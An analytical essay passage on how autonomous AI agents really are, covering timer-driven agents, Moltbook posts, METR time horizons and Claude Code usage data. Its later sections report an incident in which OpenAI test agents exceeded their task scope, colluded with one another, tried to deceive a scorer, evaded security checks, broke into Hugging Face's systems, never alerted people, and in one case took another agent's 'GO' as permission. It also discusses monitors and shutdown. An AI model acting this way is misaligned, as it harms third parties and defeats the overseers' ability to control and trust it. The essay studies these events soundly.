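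Some of the idleness may also reflect weak models, since several of the ten were small. In a later set of runs, the prompt told agents to look at the files and see what needed doing. Nine models behaved almost as they had without a task. The tenth, Claude Sonnet 4.5, worked on at least one of the planted problems in 87% of its runs, though in 35% it wrote something that contradicted the records. (It ran on different software from the others, which may have helped.)

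### When the alarm wakes the machine

Some AI agents start work when a timer goes off, much as a person gets up when an alarm clock rings.

OpenClaw is free software that connects a language model to a computer and to messaging apps. According to Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *ASTELD*, it began in November 2025 as a weekend project by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*, a page of its documentation, explains the timer, which normally goes off every 30 minutes:

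1. The software checks that the time is within any hours the user has set.
2. It looks for a checklist. If there is one but it is empty, the software skips the run to save money and never calls the model.
3. Otherwise it sends the model a standing instruction to follow the checklist strictly and not to revive old tasks. The instruction goes in the place where a message from the user would go.
4. The model either acts or replies with a code meaning that nothing needs attention, which the software discards.

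If there is no checklist, the model decides what to do. Its input contains a message from the user every half hour, even if the user is asleep. The user is still the source of the message, just as people who set an alarm the night before wake themselves.

Something other than a set time can also trigger an agent. *GenericAgent* (2026) describes a session that began because the user had been away for more than 30 minutes. The agent received no specific request and chose among built-in routines, under a policy that prohibited payments and publishing. In the *Mind Viruses* (2026) experiments, agents received an automatic message to continue their task "or find one to start". If a model replied without using a tool, it received another automatic message to carry on.

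In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran six agents based on OpenClaw for about twelve weeks, with no assigned task and a limited budget. At first a timer woke an agent every five minutes, and it used most of its daily budget waking up at night only to go back to sleep. The researchers lengthened the interval and later let agents change it themselves.

An agent that sets its own timer is like an alarm clock that sets its own alarm, but people gave the agents this option, along with their accounts, repairs and new features. The researchers also removed default instructions that discouraged self-preservation and made running out of money count as death. If an agent then saves money, it is pursuing an aim built into the design. Masumori and colleagues call the project a proof of concept, not a controlled experiment.

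### Which Moltbook posts did people prompt?

Moltbook, a discussion site meant only for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Many of its agents ran on OpenClaw and visited the site whenever their timers went off. Within days, agents had posted about their own consciousness, founded a religion called Crustafarianism and published manifestos against humanity. Some observers took this as a sign of what agents do when people leave them alone.

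People had not left them alone. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, reports that about 17,000 human accounts ran the 1.5 million agents that the site claimed, and that a security flaw let people post as any agent. To separate posts that people had prompted from posts that a timer had started, Li measured how regularly each agent posted:

$$\text{CoV} = \frac{\text{standard deviation of the gaps between posts}}{\text{average gap}}$$

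Suppose one agent posts after gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours, and another after gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours. The average gap is 4 hours for both, but the first agent's coefficient of variation (CoV) is about 0.2 and the second's is about 1.4. Li classed agents with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as influenced by people. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were classed as autonomous, 54.8% were classed as influenced by people, and the rest fell in between.

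Li then identified the first agent to post about each of six widespread themes. None of them started with a clearly regular poster. Consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency promotion started with irregular ones. The site's instructions had suggested another theme, in which agents talked about "my human".

This measure would count an alarm clock that rings at seven every morning as autonomous, even though a person chose the time, because the gaps between rings are all 24 hours and the CoV is 0. A smoke alarm goes off at irregular intervals, so it would probably count as influenced by people, even if nobody touched it. Regular timing is good evidence of a timer, but it doesn't show who decided what the machine would do when the timer went off.

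Both mistakes could happen on Moltbook. *Autoreflection* (2026) points out that an agent may post irregularly because somebody mentioned it, the site limited its rate of posting, or its owner's laptop shut down. An agent that posts regularly may be following detailed instructions. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes the files people use to specify an agent's beliefs, personality and rules for posting, and concludes that such agents are more like programmable personas than independent actors. It adds that some owners probably give their agents much more freedom than others.

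Li had no sample of posts whose origin was known, and relied mainly on a 44-hour shutdown to check the method. The results are hard to interpret. Li reports that irregular posters returned first and made up 87.7% of those posting in the first six hours, but elsewhere says that timer-driven agents resumed before people came back. People also had to log every agent in again after the shutdown, so an agent's early return shows little about who was behind its posts.

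The manifestos against humanity fell from 0.43% of posts before the shutdown to 0.06% afterwards. Li infers that they had depended on people's efforts, but they would also have declined if they were a joke that had stopped being funny. The timing doesn't prove that people wrote them, but it seems safe to conclude that Moltbook's most famous posts are not good evidence of what agents do unprompted.

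### Controls for a better experiment

A better experiment would change one human contribution at a time:

- *The prompt.* Some versions should leave out words such as "autonomous" and "explore", and each version needs several rewordings.
- *The operator.* Agents should be able to send messages but never get a reply. The researchers could then count requests for help without influencing what came next.
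- *The loop.* Some agents should be able to stop for good, while software restarts others whatever they do.
- *The classification.* Researchers should fix the categories in advance, and the people who sort the runs shouldn't know which model produced them.
- *The training.* Nobody can remove training data from a finished model, but researchers could compare models before and after their training as assistants, or train small ones on text that contains no stories about AI.

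Researchers studying a site like Moltbook would need to run some of the agents themselves to know which posts people had prompted. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers ran their own agents there. A scheduler woke the agents about every 20 minutes, and the researchers varied the wake-up prompt between groups. But all the agents had the same seven-step checklist to complete in every session, so they had a task.

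These controls can remove requests, replies and reminders, but the agents would still have a user, because an experimenter who starts a run to see what an agent does is using the agent for that purpose.

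## How far AI agents in use work without people

Many people leave an AI agent alone while it works, and developers can measure how long it runs before someone steps in. These run times are easy to confuse with METR's better-known time horizon, which measures something else.

### A five-hour task is not five hours alone

METR is a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems. To find a model's *time horizon*, it times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has the model attempt the same tasks. Models tend to do worse on tasks that take people longer. The time horizon is the task length, in skilled-human time, at which METR estimates that the model succeeds half the time. The estimate comes from fitting a curve, which we can write as

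$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}}$$

where $t$ is how long the task takes a skilled person, $h$ is the time horizon and $b$ is how steeply success falls off. When $t$ equals $h$, the model's chance of success is 50%, whatever $b$ is. If $h$ is five hours and $b$ is 1, the model should succeed at 80% of tasks that take a person an hour and a quarter, but at only 20% of those that take a person twenty hours.

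The formula doesn't include the model's own running time. A model might take twenty minutes to finish a task that takes a person five hours. An alarm clock, by contrast, runs all night without intervention, but a person could do its only mental work, comparing two times, in a second.

METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, based on how long tasks take people, was nearly five hours. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) cites this figure and explains that it measures the difficulty of tasks the model can do, not how long the model runs. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* is less careful. It says METR found that a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, "could work for 'at least' 16 hours", but METR measured success at tasks that would take people that long, and 16 hours was close to the limit of what its tests could measure.

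Models get no human help during METR's tests. Their successes there don't make it safe to leave a model alone with a task as long as its time horizon, because about half of such attempts fail and someone has to find out which ones.

### Who decides and who steps in

Anthropic's study examined AI agents in actual use, mainly its programming agent, Claude Code. It measured how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or the user interrupted it. The median was about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of these stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened slightly.

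The growth was steady and didn't jump when new models came out. Anthropic infers that better models were not the only cause, and that people could already have left the agent alone for longer than they did. Users may have come to trust it more, or given it more ambitious work.

By default, Claude Code asks for approval before each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions' experience turned this off completely in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. Experienced users seem to have switched from checking every step to watching the agent and stepping in when something looks wrong.

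The agent also stopped on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it. The most common reason was to offer the user a choice between approaches. A smoke alarm's low-battery chirp is loosely similar, but it is always the same request, whereas the agent's questions depend on the work it is doing.

Anthropic also sampled nearly a million individual actions by its customers' agents, such as running code or sending a message. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them. That figure is probably too high, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes labelled them as involving a person when they didn't. A person appeared to be involved in 67% of actions in complex work, compared with 87% in simple work.

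Some of the actions that scored highest for autonomy were hardly more than alarms. Sending meeting reminders averaged 7.6 out of 10, and monitoring email to alert operators to urgent messages averaged 7.5. An agent can work without people because its job is hard to supervise or because the job is too simple to need supervision.

A newer study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. Each instruction led to around ten actions.

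An instruction from an expert in the task typically led Claude to take 12 actions, while a novice's led to five. So an agent may run for longer without a person partly because that person contributed more before it started. Someone setting an alarm clock also contributes in advance, but they decide everything the clock will do, while even an expert leaves most of the details to Claude.

Both sets of Claude Code figures cover only interactive sessions, in which a person is there to reply. Anthropic says other sessions make up a substantial share of use, so people are probably less involved overall than these figures suggest.

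Agents that wake on a timer have regular chances to work without being asked. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave OpenClaw agents email accounts and almost unrestricted control of virtual computers for two weeks. The agents woke on OpenClaw's usual timer and could also schedule jobs, such as a briefing at seven every morning. They could have used the timer to work through long projects by themselves, but they very rarely did. They usually asked their operators for detailed instructions instead, even after an operator had told one of them to act autonomously. The timers often failed, which may partly explain this, but Shapira and colleagues saw no improvement after updating the software.

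### AI companies as users of their own agents

AI companies probably give their agents more demanding work than most customers do. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised that work, and Anthropic rated none of the work it measured as fully autonomous.

The same month, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that does clearly specified research jobs while people direct it. But people had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range. This is consistent with METR's results because the two organisations count success differently. If a researcher helps a stuck agent, OpenAI can count the task as a success, whereas in METR's tests the agent would have failed.

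OpenAI also reported that its agents did 3.1 workdays of work for each human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The figure also doesn't measure how much of the work was worth doing.

All these companies are reporting on their own products, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind its 26%. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risks of automated research and concluded that the report's survey of how people used the model provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the sample size and how Anthropic framed the questions. This criticism doesn't necessarily apply to the September figures, which come from a different exercise, but outsiders can't easily check those figures.

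OpenAI plans to have an automated researcher by March 2028. According to Fortune (2026), it would be able to set its own research questions. That would be a step from operational autonomy towards self-governance, though a small one if OpenAI still decides what the research is for.

### What OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 is better evidence about what agents do beyond their instructions, because outside investigators examined it. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks in which an agent has to use one particular weakness in a program to obtain a secret piece of text called a flag. The agents were instructed to use only that weakness and warned that any other approach would fail. But an estimated 30–40% of the tasks are impossible because the weakness can't be used to get the flag.

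OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work separately. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. They shared discoveries, divided up work and made rules about who could use what. About 700 went on to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the agents took "dangerous actions that no human directed".

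Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They inferred the agents' motives mainly from the reasoning the models write out before they act. Many agents had already worked out their flags by a forbidden method. They expected the scoring software to check their method, so they looked for ways to deceive it. The break-in seems to have been mostly an attempt to find out how the scorer worked. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 listed access to the scorer or information about it among their reasons, and 89 mentioned finding solutions or other agents' records.

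They were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version checked only the flag, so an agent that had worked out its flag could have passed by submitting it immediately.

The investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to do much of the reading. They found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they didn't have time to check its classification of the 100 agents carefully. But the agents' interest in the scorer appears throughout the messages and transcripts, so Sol probably didn't invent it.

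### Without instruction, against instruction or for an aim of one's own

"Nobody asked for it" can mean several things:

| What agents did | Had people asked for it? | Had people ruled it out? |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get the flag through the intended weakness | Yes | No |
| Exchanged messages with other agents | No | OpenAI had tried to keep them apart |
| Looked for another way to pass | No | Yes, in the instructions |
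| Broke into Hugging Face | No | Yes, since the task covered only the program under test |

Machines commonly act without instruction. A smoke alarm rings without anyone ordering it to at that moment, and an AI agent would be of little use if its user had to list every step.

An ordinary alarm can't disobey an instruction. If a clock set for seven rings at four, it is faulty. The agents could read their instructions and wrote about them. One noted that "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another accepted that the attack was outside the intended scope, but argued that its task was impossible, that its peers were taking part in the attack and that they should continue. A few agents refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email a stranger for access to data. The rules therefore had some influence, though Wijk and colleagues found that ethical doubts rarely stopped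 the agents.

Disobedience doesn't show that an agent has an aim of its own. A taxi driver who speeds after the passenger has asked them not to may be trying to get that passenger to the station on time. OpenAI first explained the incident in a similar way, saying that the models had acted only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem", as Fortune (2026) reported in July.

That account came before the full investigations, but their findings mostly support it. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks agents discussed came from a set of 198 that none of its models had solved. The agents also turned away from Hugging Face when it did not help them. One agent, which had assigned work to hundreds of others, was looking for a connection between the company's systems and the test, and it seemed to drop the attack when none was found. This would be hard to explain if breaking in had been an end in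 itself.

Some of the agents' behaviour fits this less well. Agents volunteered for experiments likely to make them fail their own tasks, so that others could learn about the scorer. One remarked that they had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary". Of the 100 sampled, 21 gave helping others as a reason for joining the attack.

The agents that the volunteers were helping had also got their tasks from OpenAI, and several of the volunteers had concluded that their own chances were already close to nil. OpenAI had also trained its models to work together in some settings, and it thinks the unauthorised cooperation grew out of this training. The agents' apparent altruism therefore doesn't require an aim that arose independently of their tasks and training.

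An agent can also take an aim from another agent. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because its user had asked only for an attack on the test program. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission. In Dennett's story, another robot can win over the sleeping owner's robot in much the same way. In both cases, the machine changes whose aim it serves but does not form its own.

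OpenAI wanted to measure the agents' skill, but the agents were trying to get a passing score. The bedside device that learns to wake its owner has the same flaw, because it selects sounds for their effect on a sensor in the mattress. Training had probably made the problem worse in the agents. OpenAI found that during one training run, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the systems around them, and that the training then reinforced this behavior. Nobody at OpenAI meant to give the agents the aim of passing by any means available, and the agents didn't adopt it after considering alternatives.

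A direct test would be to tell some agents truthfully that the scorer checks only the flag. If they submitted it and stopped, they had been trying to pass. If they continued to explore other companies' systems, we would need another explanation. OpenAI has tried a different change, running the models with the instructions and surrounding software that it uses for ChatGPT. Their tendency to break into infrastructure during these tests could then fall to less than a hundredth of what it had been. The agents may have acted without anyone's direction, but their behavior depended heavily on how people had set up the test.

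### What it takes to stop an agent

None of the agents alerted a person to what was happening. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six that considered it, and one of these wrote, "We can notify? No user." OpenAI was that agent's user, since it was running the test for its own purposes, but nobody was present to tell.

OpenAI could have shut down its own test at any time, if the right people had known there was a reason to. One of its teams had noticed an agent using a message board in late May, but the people leading the response to a security problem in early July didn't know how much the agents were communicating. OpenAI has software that monitors models' written reasoning, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company believes the current version of that software would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in.

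Many agents stopped at once early on 12 July, probably because an outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. One of them assumed the server was overloaded and decided to wait until it recovered. Other agents turned back to OpenAI's own systems and carried on until 19 July, when a security alert led OpenAI to start shutting down the tests.

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) argues that stopping a machine is an institutional practice that takes more than a button. Somebody needs the authority to stop it, enough evidence to justify doing so and the technical means. Stopping an AI agent's activity in one place may leave it running in another. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts station, and his clothing caught in the steps. The stop button was clearly marked, but people walked past for more than twenty minutes before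 a member of staff stopped the escalator. The man died ten days later. Perez also had two language models classify reports of harm involving AI. By their classification, nobody had stopped the system in roughly 80% of 1,213 incidents.

A machine that people can interrupt may still work without their help. On its default settings, Claude Code waits for approval, so the work stops if the user goes out for lunch. With automatic approval, the work continues unless the user stops it. Similarly, an alarm clock's owner can switch it off at any point in the night, but it rings if the owner does nothing.

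Being able to switch a machine off doesn't show whose aims it has. Police can stop a bank robber who is acting on their own aims, and a falling rock has no aims even if nobody can stop it.

It might be more revealing to see whether a machine resists being stopped. Perez warns that a sufficiently capable system could work around attempts to halt it. The agents at Hugging Face did evade automatic security checks that got in their way. But Wijk and colleagues found little sign that the agents were trying to hide from people, and the agents' attempts to falsify their own records were directed at the scorer. Clearer resistance would still be ambiguous. An agent can't pass a test once somebody has switched it off, so an aim that people had given it would be reason enough to avoid a shutdown.

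OpenAI has since set up its monitoring software to page staff with alerts. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is an alarm in the chemical engineers' sense, because it calls for an operator's response. OpenAI eventually wants severe problems to trigger shutdowns automatically, as high pressure does in a chemical plant. People would then rely on one machine to stop another, but they would still decide in advance what justifies a shutdown, much as a committee decides how much smoke should set off a horn.
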